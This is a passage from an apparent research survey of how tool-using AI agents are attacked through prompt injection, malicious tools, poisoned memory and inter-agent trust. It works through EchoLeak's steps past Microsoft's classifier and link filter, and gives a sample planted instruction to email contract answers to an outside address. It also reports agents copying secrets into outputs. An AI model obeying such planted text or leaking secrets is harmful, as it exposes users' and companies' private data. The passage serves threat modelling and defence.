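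Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once in ten attempts, but only 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded overall. The most reliable chain, which fetched a web page, read a local file and emailed the file out, worked eight times in ten. The chain that never worked was meant to take items from a work-planning board and leak them through the name of a folder in a music collection.

The researchers think this chain failed because its tools were so loosely related. Ten chains are too few to show whether this is right. If it is, multiplying the number of tools in each role overstates the danger, because it gives the music folder the same weight as the mail sender.

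The choice of model made a bigger difference. The researchers ran the page-file-mail chain with several models in five different programs, using three wordings of the hostile text. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked the file in 53 of 75 attempts and DeepSeek R1 in 45 of 60. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never leaked it in 75 attempts each. All the models had the same three tools and the same single combination, so counting combinations could not have predicted the differences in their leak rates.

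The program around the model may also matter. GPT-4.1 leaked the file 12 times, 9 of them in OpenAI's Codex, but Zhao and colleagues conclude that each model behaves similarly across programs.

GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet may still be vulnerable despite the zeros, because the researchers tried them on only one chain with three fixed wordings, and a determined attacker would keep changing the text. However, all the successful attacks were on agents that acted without approval, and requiring a person to confirm each message might have stopped some of those attacks. Zhao and colleagues cite Anthropic usage statistics suggesting that about 20% of new users and over 40% of experienced ones turn on full automatic approval.

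### One malicious tool among honest ones

These attacks used only legitimate tools. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Liao and Cui, 2025) studied what happens when a developer unknowingly installs a malicious tool. A model chooses tools by reading their descriptions, so an attacker can describe a malicious tool as a helper for a popular one and get the agent to call it immediately before or after the popular tool.

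Their main example targets a tool that searches YouTube and expects its input as a comma-separated list. A malicious tool is advertised as preparing that list. It does so, but it changes any search for a certain political candidate to look for a scandal about that candidate. Another malicious tool is advertised as checking financial data but raises every share price by 10%. A third is advertised as validating a location before the agent looks up the nearest airport, and requests the user's current physical address to compare with that location. The researchers call stealing other tools' data "harvesting" and corrupting it "polluting".

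The version of *Les Dissonances* that Li, Cui and colleagues presented at the NDSS security symposium in 2026 reports tests of 66 tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, two widely used kits for building agents. For each tool, an automated program wrote two malicious companions, one to run before it and one to run after it, and gave a GPT-4o agent five tasks with each companion. With 50 of the 66 tools, the agent called a malicious companion in at least one task. Companions harvested data from 48 tools and polluted the data of 45.

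This experiment comes closer than the others to testing the count of ordered pairs. The 66 tools gave 132 pairings, counting "before" and "after" separately, and the malicious companion got the agent to call it in 82 of them. It succeeded 47 times when it was meant to run before the other tool and 35 times when it was meant to run after. When one tool is designed to interfere, a large share of the possible pairs can be dangerous, unlike the support desk pairs that start with the mail sender.

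But the program wrote new malicious tools for every target and often improved their descriptions when they did badly, so the study does not show that one malicious tool could attach itself to 50 others. One success in five is also a low threshold, and the researchers tested only the 66 of an initial 281 tools that they could run without paid accounts or complicated setup. Above all, somebody has to install the malicious tool. Li, Cui and colleagues argue that this is realistic because developers import tools in bundles and public collections do little vetting.

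Better models were more vulnerable to this attack. Companions that ran before their target succeeded in 75% of attempts with GPT-4o, 58% with GPT-OSS 120B and 26% with the smaller Llama 4 Scout. The researchers think this is because a capable model understands why a search tool might need its input prepared, while Llama often missed the connection or produced invalid tool calls.

GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet resisted every attempt in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, but those attacks were quite different from these. A web page that tells an agent to mail out a private file gives the model something suspicious to notice, whereas a tool that offers to format a list does not. A company therefore can't assume that a model good at refusing hostile instructions will also be good at choosing trustworthy tools. Li, Cui and colleagues also tried four existing defences on ten of the tools, but these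 didn't help much. The success rate for companions that ran first fell from 78% to between 60% and 77%.

### Harmless requests that add up

The user can also be the attacker. *STAC* (2025), short for "sequential tool attack chaining", tested conversations in which each request looks innocent but the sequence causes harm. At the support desk, a dishonest clerk might ask the agent to export the customer list, then to move it to a folder on the shared drive, and later to share that folder with a supplier, though an honest clerk might make any one of these requests.

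According to Schneider and colleagues, the individual requests in *STAC* had a harmfulness of less than 2%, yet the full sequences succeeded more than 90% of the time across eight models. The best defence reduced the success rate by 28.8%, which could mean percentage points or a share of the original rate. Either way, more than 60% of the attacks would still have succeeded.

The researchers constructed these sequences to be harmful, so the success rate measures how often such attacks work once someone has designed them, not what fraction of all possible sequences is dangerous. The result is still a problem for any safeguard that judges each request separately.

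### Leaks without an attacker

Li, Sun and colleagues tested agents without an attacker. The tasks were legitimate and none of the tools were malicious, but the files, databases and web pages contained fake passwords and access keys. The researchers recorded each tool call and searched for exact copies of those secrets in places the agent had written to. They gave five models 147 tasks, many of them in several versions of the workspace, and collected 3,615 traces, each a record of a complete run.

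Some tasks require an agent to copy secrets, such as a request to copy everything in a folder that contains passwords. The researchers therefore based their main measure on tasks that asked for something new, such as a summary or a script, where the agent could have left the secrets out. The models still included them in some runs, from 11.5% for GPT-5.2 to 41.3% for MiniMax-M2.7.

The route the data took mattered even more than the model. With GPT-5.4, secrets spread in 74% of runs when the agent moved information from a web browser to local storage, but in only 3% when it wrote documentation from files, and never when the secrets just happened to be nearby. These figures include the tasks that required copying. The researchers suggest that a web page is harder to clean because it arrives as one block of text, without columns the agent could leave out. On this evidence, a threat model that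 gives every pair of tools the same weight will badly misjudge the risk.

Connecting two tools creates the opportunity for a leak, but the model and its instructions strongly influence whether it happens. Li, Sun and colleagues call the leaks a structural side effect of how the workflow connects its tools, but their own results suggest that this is only partly true. When they gave GPT-5.4 detailed instructions about which information to leave out, its rate on the main measure fell from 13.9% to 0.3%. The same instructions helped less with MiniMax-M2.7, whose overall leak rate in a related test fell from 51% to 27%.

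Many of the leaks also only copied a secret from one place on the machine to another, such as from a settings file to a script, which does not by itself mean that anyone has stolen it. But each copy gives a later attack another place to find the secret. Suppose a clerk asks the support agent to summarise a courier's settings page and save the summary on the shared drive, and the agent includes the account password. A stranger who later fools the agent no longer needs to steer it to the settings page, because the password is also on the shared drive.

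The researchers wrote the tasks themselves, and their eight servers did not include email or cloud storage, so the rates may not apply to a real office. The rates may also be too low, because the search for exact copies misses secrets that the agent paraphrased or encoded.

### What happens as tools are added

None of these studies measured how attack success changes with the number of tools. Zhao and colleagues used three tools in every chain, and Li, Sun and colleagues kept the same eight servers throughout. Comparing the applications in *ChainFuzzer* could have given a rough idea of this relationship if they differed much in size, but Wu and colleagues report only totals and averages for tools and vulnerabilities.

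The tool counts in *Parasites in the Toolchain* do allow a calculation. Suppose someone gives an agent tools picked at random from the 12,230, and treat every tool that the researchers did not confirm as harmless. The chance that the agent ends up with all three roles is then as follows:

| Number of tools | Chance of having all three roles |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 20 | 7% |
| 50 | 38% |
| 100 | 75% |

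Going from 10 tools to 20 multiplies the chance by about five, rather than doubling it, because all three roles have to be present. The increase slows later because a probability cannot exceed 100%, but the number of combinations keeps growing with roughly the cube of the number of tools.

People don't choose tools at random. The support desk needed all three roles just to answer its mail, while an agent that only does arithmetic might never have any of them. The table is best read as a warning against adding tools without considering what they do.

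Schneider and colleagues did a similar calculation for written security policies. In the more permissive of two settings, 42.5% of pairs and 60.5% of triples broke their rules. Part of that increase is automatic, because any triple that contains a forbidden pair is also forbidden. Like the table, the calculation describes what the tools would allow and involves no attacks on a running agent.

An experiment to measure how attack success changes as tools are added would keep the model, the task and the hostile message the same. One group of agents would get tools that play dangerous roles, and another would get the same number of harmless tools, such as calculators and unit converters. If attacks became more successful only in the first group, the tools' roles would explain the increase. If success changed equally in both groups, the length of the tool list might be affecting how the model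 chooses.

The experiment would have to measure how many different routes work as well as how often an attack succeeds. A second customer database doesn't necessarily make it easier to steal from the first, so the success rate of a given attack could stay the same while the number of possible thefts doubled. The support company has to deal with every working route, because an attacker needs only one.

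## Data flows between layers and between agents

Most experiments on tool combinations follow text from one tool to the next. Hostile text can also pass through parts of a system that are not usually considered tools, such as a memory store, a log or another agent. To find these routes, an analyst needs a map of the whole system. MAESTRO, one such map, divides an agent system into seven layers.

### The seven layers of MAESTRO

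Huang (2025) proposed MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, a post on the blog of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. Using MAESTRO, an analyst assigns every part of the system to a layer (a level of the agent's architecture), lists the threats to each layer, and then looks for threats that involve more than one layer.

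Suppose the support company has added a memory store, where the agent saves notes for later sessions. The layers then look like this:

| Layer | At the support desk | One threat to the layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language model, which the company rents | Someone hides a trigger in the model that sets off harmful behaviour |
| 2. Data operations | Mailbox, customer records, shared drive, memory store | Someone plants false data |
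| 3. Agent frameworks | The program that runs the agent's loop, and its tools | A software library contains malicious code |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The server and network the program runs on | An intruder moves from one machine to others |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | The log of tool calls, the monitoring screen | The log exposes private data |
| 6. Security and compliance | Logins, permissions, access tokens | An attacker evades a security system |
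| 7. Agent ecosystem | Customers, clerks, suppliers, partner guests, websites | Someone impersonates a legitimate agent |

Sorting parts into layers takes some judgement, so two careful analysts can draw the same system differently. *Templates*, part of an online playbook for MAESTRO, tells analysts to list a component under every layer where it operates. An MCP server, for instance, goes in layer 3 because it defines tools and in layer 4 because it runs on a machine.

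A cross-layer threat exploits the connections between layers. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure that hosts an agent (layer 4) and plants data in the agent's data store (layer 2). The next model update includes training on that data, which corrupts the model (layer 1). This last step happens only if someone trains the model on the data store. The support company rents its model, so a false note in its memory store would not change the model, but the agent could still read the note and act on it.

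### Twelve direct flows out of 42

Each of seven layers can send data to six others, so a system can have at most 42 directed flows between layers, or 21 pairs if direction doesn't matter. To find the actual number at the support desk, we can count only the flows in which data passes directly from a part in one layer to a part in another while the agent works.

| Layers | What passes between them |
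|---|---|
| 7 → 2 | Customers' emails reach the mailbox and suppliers' files reach the drive |
| 7 → 3 and 3 → 7 | Requests, web pages and chat messages come in, and replies and web requests go out |
| 2 → 3 and 3 → 2 | The program reads mail, records, files and notes, and it sends searches and saves notes |
| 3 → 1 and 1 → 3 | The program sends the prompt, and the model returns text or a request for a tool call |
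| 3 → 6 and 6 → 3 | The program presents its credentials, and the access system allows or refuses the call |
| 3 → 5 | The program logs each tool call |
| 4 → 5 | The server reports its load |
| 5 → 7 | A manager reads the logs |

This makes 12 directed flows between 8 pairs of layers. Another analyst might also count the clerks' own logins, or staff opening the shared drive without the agent, but the total would still be far below 42. Nine of the 12 flows start or end in layer 3, because the program around the model handles almost everything.

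Protections can add flows too. If a clerk has to approve outgoing mail on a review screen in layer 5, the decision passes from the clerk to the screen and from the screen to the program. These two flows bring the total to 14.

But data can still travel between two layers that have no direct flow between them. A supplier cannot write to the model directly, for example, but a supplier's file can reach it through the drive and the program. If indirect routes count, including those where a person reads a log and then types a request, 36 of the 42 directed pairs are connected. The other six are the pairs that lead into layer 4, because nothing in the table writes to the server. If the company gave the agent a tool that runs code on that server, all 42 pairs would be connected.

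Many of these routes, like many chains of tool calls, carry nothing harmful. The harmful ones are hard to identify in advance because, as Kim and colleagues point out, data in an agent can flow from any untrusted input to any output. In an ordinary program, the programming language and access controls restrict where data can go.

*MAESTRO for Single-Agent Systems*, another part of the playbook, suggests that a team with one agent check only four cross-layer patterns. In one of them, the model invents a fact, and the error spreads through the agent's data and leads the agent to misuse a tool. In another, reviewers get more requests than they can handle and come to trust the agent's output too readily. A list of four is far more practical than a list of 42, but a team that checks nothing else could miss a route that exists only in its own system.

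### One hostile line, five boundaries

In one possible attack, someone takes over a supplier's account and leaves a price list on the shared drive. The list includes an added instruction for the assistant to also send all answers about this supplier's contract to an outside address, and to remember this instruction. A clerk then asks the support agent about the supplier's delivery terms, and the agent's search returns the price list.

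| Step | Boundary crossed | What a check there could confirm | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file reaches the drive (7 → 2) | Between the supplier and the company's files | The login is valid and the file has no virus | The extra line is meant for a model |
| The program adds the file to the prompt (2 → 3 → 1) | Between stored data and instructions | The agent may read this file | The model may obey the line |
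| The model requests an email to the outside address (1 → 3 → 7) | Between the model's output and a real action | The agent may send mail | The idea came from the supplier's file |
| The agent saves the rule as a note (3 → 2) | Between this session and lasting records | The agent may write notes | The note repeats a stranger's words |
| Another clerk's session loads the note a week later (2 → 3 → 1) | Between one session and the next | The note comes from the company's own store | The price list that explains the note is no longer in the prompt |

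Every check in the table can be correct about its own layer and still let the attack continue. To stop the attack, a check at the third step would need information from the first step showing that a supplier's text led to the request.

In the last two steps, saving and loading a note uses the same flows between layers 2 and 3 as any other reading and writing, so the layer map doesn't show that the text has moved into another person's session. In the talk *Every Component Passed Review*, security architect Christian Schneider makes memory one of five zones, alongside inputs, planning, tool use and messages between agents, and treats every transfer between zones as a trust boundary. In his example, a summary that the agent writes for one user on Tuesday becomes context for a different user on Friday. He says a data flow diagram without these boundaries is little more than a component diagram.

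The two maps work well together. Schneider's *Threat modeling agentic AI* uses the zones to find where attacks enter and spread, and MAESTRO's layers to check which components those attacks involve.

The attack fails at the second step if the search never returns the planted file, but an attacker can write the file to match likely questions. Christian Schneider cites research in which attacks on a simple search system succeeded more than 90% of the time with just five planted documents among millions. He adds that the more elaborate search methods companies use weaken the effect but don't eliminate it.

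### EchoLeak

Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, demonstrated a real attack that resembles the first three steps. They targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how a single email could make Copilot leak private data without the employee clicking on anything. The vulnerability's identifier is CVE-2025-32711.

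The attack had four stages, and Microsoft had a protection in place at three of them:

1. An outsider emails an employee. Microsoft had a classifier to keep prompt injections away from the model, but the researchers worded the email as if its instructions were for the human recipient, and the classifier missed it.
2. The employee later asks Copilot an ordinary question. Copilot's search retrieves the email along with internal documents, because the researchers wrote it to seem relevant to many topics.
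3. The model follows the email's instructions. It picks out the most sensitive information in its prompt and puts it in the web address of an image in its answer. Microsoft had a filter to remove outside links, but the filter didn't recognise every way of writing one.
4. The employee's browser tries to load the image. A security policy limited it to approved websites, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch outside addresses on request, so it passed the data on to the attacker's server.

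Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text gets the model to use trusted data without the user's consent. In MAESTRO's terms, the email moved from layer 7 to layer 2 and then through layer 3 to the model. The private data then returned through layer 3 to layer 7.

A table of tool roles might have missed this attack. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out that Copilot could not send emails on its own, so an analyst might have concluded that it had no outbound tool. But the window that displayed its answers served as one.

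Aim Labs found EchoLeak in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in May, before the public disclosure in June. Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers, so EchoLeak shows that an attack on a widely used product was possible, but not that anyone lost data.

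EchoLeak relied partly on a faulty link filter, which missed valid links. Someone testing the filter by itself could have found the fault, and Ravia describes the chain as a mixture of traditional and AI vulnerabilities. Christian Schneider uses EchoLeak as his main example of a system whose components all passed review, but he goes too far in saying that what went wrong "wasn't a bug". The fourth step is better evidence for cross-layer threats, because it was reasonable for the policy to trust a Microsoft service and useful for that service to fetch outside content, but together they let the data out.

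A similar attack, ShadowLeak, worked on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. A crafted email contained instructions for the agent to find private information in the inbox and visit a web address that included it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the user's browser and their company's monitoring might have no record of the request, because it came from OpenAI's servers. OpenAI fixed this in August 2025, and there was no sign of a public campaign against users.

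### A test on a network-monitoring agent

Neither of these attacks depended on memory. In *Securing Agentic AI*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) used MAESTRO to model the threats to an agent they had built, then tested an attack on its memory. The agent captures traffic on a computer network, uses a language model to look for attacks and faults, and reports to a dashboard. It also adjusts its own settings, such as how long to record traffic, based on a history file.

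The researchers listed ten threats and assigned each one a main layer and other layers it could affect. Every threat could affect at least one other layer, and together the threats covered 22 of the 42 directed pairs of layers. Four of those 22 pairs come only from one very broad threat, in which an attacker exploits coordination between agents. The assignments also depended on judgement. When the researchers later scored the threats, they gave four of the ten a different main layer.

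Each threat's score was the product of its ratings for likelihood, impact and ease of exploitation, each from 1 to 3. Resource exhaustion, in which an attacker overloads the agent, received the maximum score of 27. Knowledge base poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information, received 9, tied for the lowest score.

They then tested these two threats. In the first test, they replayed recorded attack traffic at 10,000 packets per second. The dashboard normally updated every 7 to 8 seconds, but during the attack the interval grew to more than 13 seconds. (One passage gives the increase as about 13 times, which doesn't fit the other figures.)

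In the second test, they added 20 false reports of severe attacks to the history file. The agent, which would normally record traffic for a period such as 34 seconds, then chose much longer recordings. These produced a huge file that slowed its detection of attacks and used a lot of memory and processing power. Poisoned data in layer 2 had changed a decision in layer 3 and overloaded the machine in layer 4, so one of the lowest-scored threats had triggered the highest-scored one.

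This is a clear example of a cross-layer threat, but it is weaker support for MAESTRO than Zambare and colleagues suggest. They edited the history file by hand, so the test doesn't show how an outsider could reach it. The first test shows little about AI, since a flood of traffic can slow down any monitoring program. They tested two of the ten threats, on one machine, and didn't test any of the defences they recommend. They didn't compare MAESTRO with another method, so we can't tell whether a team using STRIDE would have found the same problems.

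### Channels between several agents

If n agents can all send messages to one another, there are n(n-1) channels between them, which is also the number of ordered pairs of n tools. In a hub design, where one agent coordinates the others and they exchange messages only with it, there are 2(n-1) channels.

| Number of agents | Channels if all can talk | Channels with a hub |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
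| 5 | 20 | 8 |
| 10 | 90 | 18 |
| 20 | 380 | 38 |

With a hub, the number of channels grows only in proportion to the number of agents, but the risk doesn't fall as much as the number of channels does. If the coordinator forwards whatever it receives, text from any of the ten agents can still reach any other, so all 90 routes exist, 72 of them in two steps. The hub's main advantage is that the company can inspect all messages in one place. But Huang warns that an attacker who takes over a higher-level agent can also manipulate those below it.

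### Inherited trust and cascading failure

OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies OWASP's earlier list of agent threats to systems of cooperating agents. *Threat Taxonomy*, a part of the MAESTRO playbook that draws on the guide, starts with 15 core threats and adds 32 more, sorted by layer. It lists kinds of threat to look for but doesn't estimate how often they occur. *Case Studies*, from the same playbook, describes the guide's cases, such as an agent that reimburses expenses, as plausible scenarios rather than real incidents.

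Two risks on OWASP's top-ten list for agents show why channels between agents are dangerous. According to Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic Top 10 Survival Guide*, an agent can gain privileges through inherited roles or permissions that another agent passed on unintentionally, and a single fault can spread through linked agents. The second risk, called cascading failure, doesn't require an attacker. For example, if one agent misreads a refund limit of $20 as $200, another may pay out the larger amount.

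A scenario from Christian Schneider's talk illustrates inherited trust with four agents that run a customer service desk. A triage agent talks to customers, a knowledge agent looks up documents and past tickets, a transaction agent changes accounts and moves money, and a supervisor agent approves and logs actions. A customer hides an instruction in a support ticket. The triage agent includes the instruction in its description of the case, and the transaction agent changes an account because it treats messages from the triage agent as authoritative. The supervisor agent logs the change as legitimate, since every agent followed the procedure.

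The company decided that the transaction agent could trust the triage agent, and that the triage agent should read messages from the public. Together, these decisions let customers give orders to the transaction agent and so reach the company's money, even though the company never decided to allow this. Checking the triage agent's identity wouldn't help, because the message does come from the triage agent.

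Long chains of agents may be less dangerous than this suggests, because an agent that rewrites the message may leave out the hostile part. For example, if each agent passed the hostile part on half the time, it would survive three transfers only one time in eight. The real rate would depend on the models and the message. Some systems pass messages on word for word, which removes this protection.

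### Flows missing from the diagram

An analyst can count only the channels they know about. Suppose a company runs 100 agents on separate tasks and intends to keep them isolated, so its diagram shows no channels between them. However, all the agents can read and write files in the same temporary folder, which the diagram omits.

The folder works like a hub. If each of the 100 agents has one connection for reading and one for writing, 200 connections link all 9,900 ordered pairs of agents. Because the diagram omits the folder, it also omits these 9,900 possible routes.

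Any place that one agent can write to and another can read is a possible channel between them, even if they can't message each other. If the support company gave its sales and support teams separate agents, the agents could influence each other through the shared drive, the team chat, the customer records or a common memory store. An analyst can look for these channels by listing what each agent can read and write, then comparing the lists. The lists have to show the permissions the agents actually hold, because the permissions the designers intended would leave out the same channels as the diagram.

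## Repeated steps, repeated attacks and changing systems

Even a diagram that includes every shared folder describes the system at one moment. Once the system is running, "iteration" can mean three things, which cause different problems. The agent takes many steps to finish a task, and more steps let it combine more tools. An attacker can try again after a failure, and more attempts improve the odds of success. The company also keeps changing the model, the tools and the permissions, which can invalidate an analysis that was correct when the team wrote it.

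### Steps within a task

With six tools there are 36 possible sequences of two calls and 60,466,176 of ten, because each extra call multiplies the total by six. Nobody could review every ten-call sequence, but most are equivalent for security. The risk of data theft depends on whether the agent has read outside text, whether it has read private data, and whether it has made an outbound call since reading both. If the agent has read no private data, reading twelve emails leaves it in the same position as reading one.

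Every sequence therefore leaves the support desk in one of five situations. This table shows how many sequences end in each, given the six tools' roles and with repeated calls allowed.

| What the agent has done | 2 calls | 3 calls | 5 calls | 10 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read neither outside text nor private data | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Read outside text only | 15 | 63 | 1,023 | 1,048,575 |
| Read private data only | 3 | 7 | 31 | 1,023 |
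| Read both, with no outbound call since | 14 | 85 | 1,801 | 2,063,534 |
| Read both, then made an outbound call | 3 | 60 | 4,920 | 57,353,043 |

The sequences in the last row, which permit a theft, make up 8% of two-call sequences, 28% of three-call, 63% of five-call and 95% of ten-call. The sceptic is therefore right that most sequences are harmless only when tasks are short. A longer task gives the agent more opportunities to pick up whatever it still lacked for a theft.

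The count treats all sequences as equally likely, although some are more likely than others. This hardly matters for the support desk, because its everyday routine of reading a message, looking up the customer and sending a reply reaches the last row in three calls.

For other kinds of harm, the analyst must track what the agent has stored and what authority it has gained. Suppose two sessions read the same hostile email, but only one saves a note about it. That note can still cause harm after both sessions end. Kim and colleagues divide agents into those with no memory, those that remember within a session, and those whose memory persists across sessions. Similarly, if a clerk authorises a bulk export at the sixth step, a hostile line that the agent read at the second step can then do more damage.

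Each new yes-or-no fact at most doubles the number of situations. Adding one fact for stored outside text and another for extra authority gives at most 20 situations, which is still manageable.

An investigator reading the log of a finished run has only one sequence of calls to examine. Each call could have influenced every later call, so a run of k calls contains k(k-1)/2 possible influences, or 45 for ten calls and 4,950 for a hundred.

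Agents are also taking on longer tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though a later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and it considers measurements beyond that length unreliable with its current tasks. These times refer to human work and can't be converted into a number of tool calls. But longer tasks usually need more calls, and every page or message that an agent reads gives an attacker another opportunity.

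### The repeated-attempt formula

If each attempt at an attack succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1-p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1-(1-p)^k. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, 63% in 100 and 99% in 500. An attacker who can email the support address can make 100 attempts in an afternoon.

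The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of how the others turn out. Suppose an attacker has 100 possible goals and makes 100 attempts at each. If every attempt has a 1% chance of success, the attacker can expect to achieve about 63 goals. If attempts at one goal always succeed and attempts at the other 99 always fail, the average success rate is still 1%, but the attacker achieves only one goal. Whenever success rates vary between goals, applying the formula to the average rate overestimates the number of goals the attacker will achieve.

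Attack attempts can also be too similar to count separately. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a red team (people or programs that attack a system to test it) may find many attacks that are all one attack repeated. If a thousand hostile emails reword a single trick, a model that recognises the trick may refuse all of them.

Published results show both effects. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time in one attempt, 33.6% within 10 and 63% within 100. Using the 4.7% rate, the formula predicts 38% within 10 attempts, which is fairly close, and 99% within 100, which is much too high.

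The system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's safety report on the model, allows a similar comparison for three kinds of work. The figures below are for the model with extended thinking and no extra safeguards.

| Work | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken, by the formula | Scenarios actually broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | about 27 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
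| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.54% | about 9 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 3.70% | about 41 of 129 | 11 of 129 |

In the screen test, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. The success rate was about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other thirteen, so the average of 0.54% doesn't match the rate in any of them. A company would need to know whether its own agent's work is more like the scenario where attacks succeeded or the ones where they all failed.

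### Current success rates

Several developers now use the same benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems. The benchmark grew out of a public competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff of OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and government institutes in the US and UK. Participants looked for hidden instructions that would make an agent leak or destroy data, compromise a system or send money. Anthropic says its Opus 5 tests used a selection of 1,130 attacks that worked well across several models, with duplicates removed.

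On that set, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a larger set of 1,810 attacks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* provides newer independent results, and Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers don't train on them. Some of the tracker's figures appear in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

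| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Anthropic, 1,130 attacks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Anthropic, 1,130 attacks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI, 1,810 attacks |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI, 1,810 attacks |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | iAfrica, from the tracker |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | Fakti.bg, from the tracker |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | iAfrica, from the tracker |

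Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% are not directly comparable because they come from different test sets, and Sol did worse on the larger one. The test conditions also differed: OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards, while Anthropic tested its own models without additional ones. Comparing each model with Sol on the same set is safer, and on that measure Astra's rate was about a third of Sol's and Opus 5's was a tenth.

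Changing the set of attacks can reverse which of two models is more vulnerable. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect attacks in OpenAI's own tests succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol and 2.94% against Luna, both versions of GPT-5.6. Luna did worse on Gray Swan's benchmark, where attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 43.9% of the time, compared with 20.0% for Sol. TechRepublic cautions that such percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use.

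OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts in the latest version of its indirect tests, up from 96.23% for Sol. This is a large improvement, but at a failure rate of 0.21%, an attacker would still have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 330 attempts, if the attempts were independent.

Safeguards around the model can lower these rates further. With its strongest safeguards on, Anthropic found no successful attack on Opus 5 in any of the 129 browsing scenarios. That result is still statistically compatible with attacks succeeding in about 2% of similar scenarios.

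### Attackers who learn and attackers who get caught

An adaptive attacker studies each failure and changes the next attempt. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1-(1-p₁)(1-p₂)...(1-pₖ), where pᵢ is the chance that attempt i succeeds if all earlier attempts failed. Suppose the first attempt has a 1% chance and the attacker learns enough from each failure to add one percentage point to the next. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 43%, compared with 10% for an attacker who learns nothing.

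A low success rate may therefore mean only that the tester was a poor attacker. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to find prompt injections and compared it with human red-teamers on a copy of the competition described by Dziemian and colleagues. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the humans.

This also matters for the coding results in Anthropic's card. The testers tuned their automated attacker against earlier models, then ran it on Opus 5. An attacker tuned against Opus 5 might have succeeded in more than 13 of the 40 scenarios.

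On the other hand, Anthropic points out that real attackers usually know less than its testers about the system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. If each failed attempt has a probability d of getting the attacker caught and shut out, the chance that the attacker ever succeeds becomes p/(p+d-pd). With p at 1% and d at 5%, an attacker with unlimited attempts has about a 17% chance of succeeding, compared with 100% without detection.

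Detection deters attackers less when they don't care which company falls victim. According to the same card, one hostile text on a public page or in a shared document can compromise any agent that processes it. If 10,000 agents read such a page and each has a 0.2% chance of obeying it, the attacker can expect 20 successes. That expected number is the same whether or not the attempts are independent, but if all the agents use the same model, the results may cluster, with many agents obeying one text and none obeying another.

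### Poisoned memory

Some attacks continue after the attacker has stopped. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, reviewed 98 sources and divided the life of an attack into six stages, from the insertion of hostile content to detection and recovery. They found that this content is often inserted and activated at different times and in different components.

The price list that led the support agent to save a hostile note for later sessions is an attack of this kind. A tester could easily miss it, because the note about a supplier looks plausible when the agent saves it in the first session, and nothing goes wrong in the second session if the agent starts with an empty memory. A useful test has to keep the memory and run both sessions in order.

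With poisoned memory, every session that loads the note is another attempt to mislead the model, even if the attacker sends nothing more. Changing the supplier's password would block new files from the attacker but leave the note in place.

Kim and colleagues classify memory poisoning as an attack that requires access to the agent's internal components, and they consider it less practical than planting text outside the agent. This classification fits the test by Zambare and colleagues, who edited the history file by hand, but it underestimates the danger at the support desk, where the agent writes the note itself after reading a supplier's file.

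### Permissions that accumulate

Companies often add permissions for a particular job and forget to remove them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. The organisation checks these permissions only when it deploys the agent, and other agents gradually come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses, and can use the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

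In this scenario, the risk grew without any new permissions because other agents started to rely on the procurement agent, which changed the consequences of its existing permissions. A review that looked only for new permissions would have missed the added risk.

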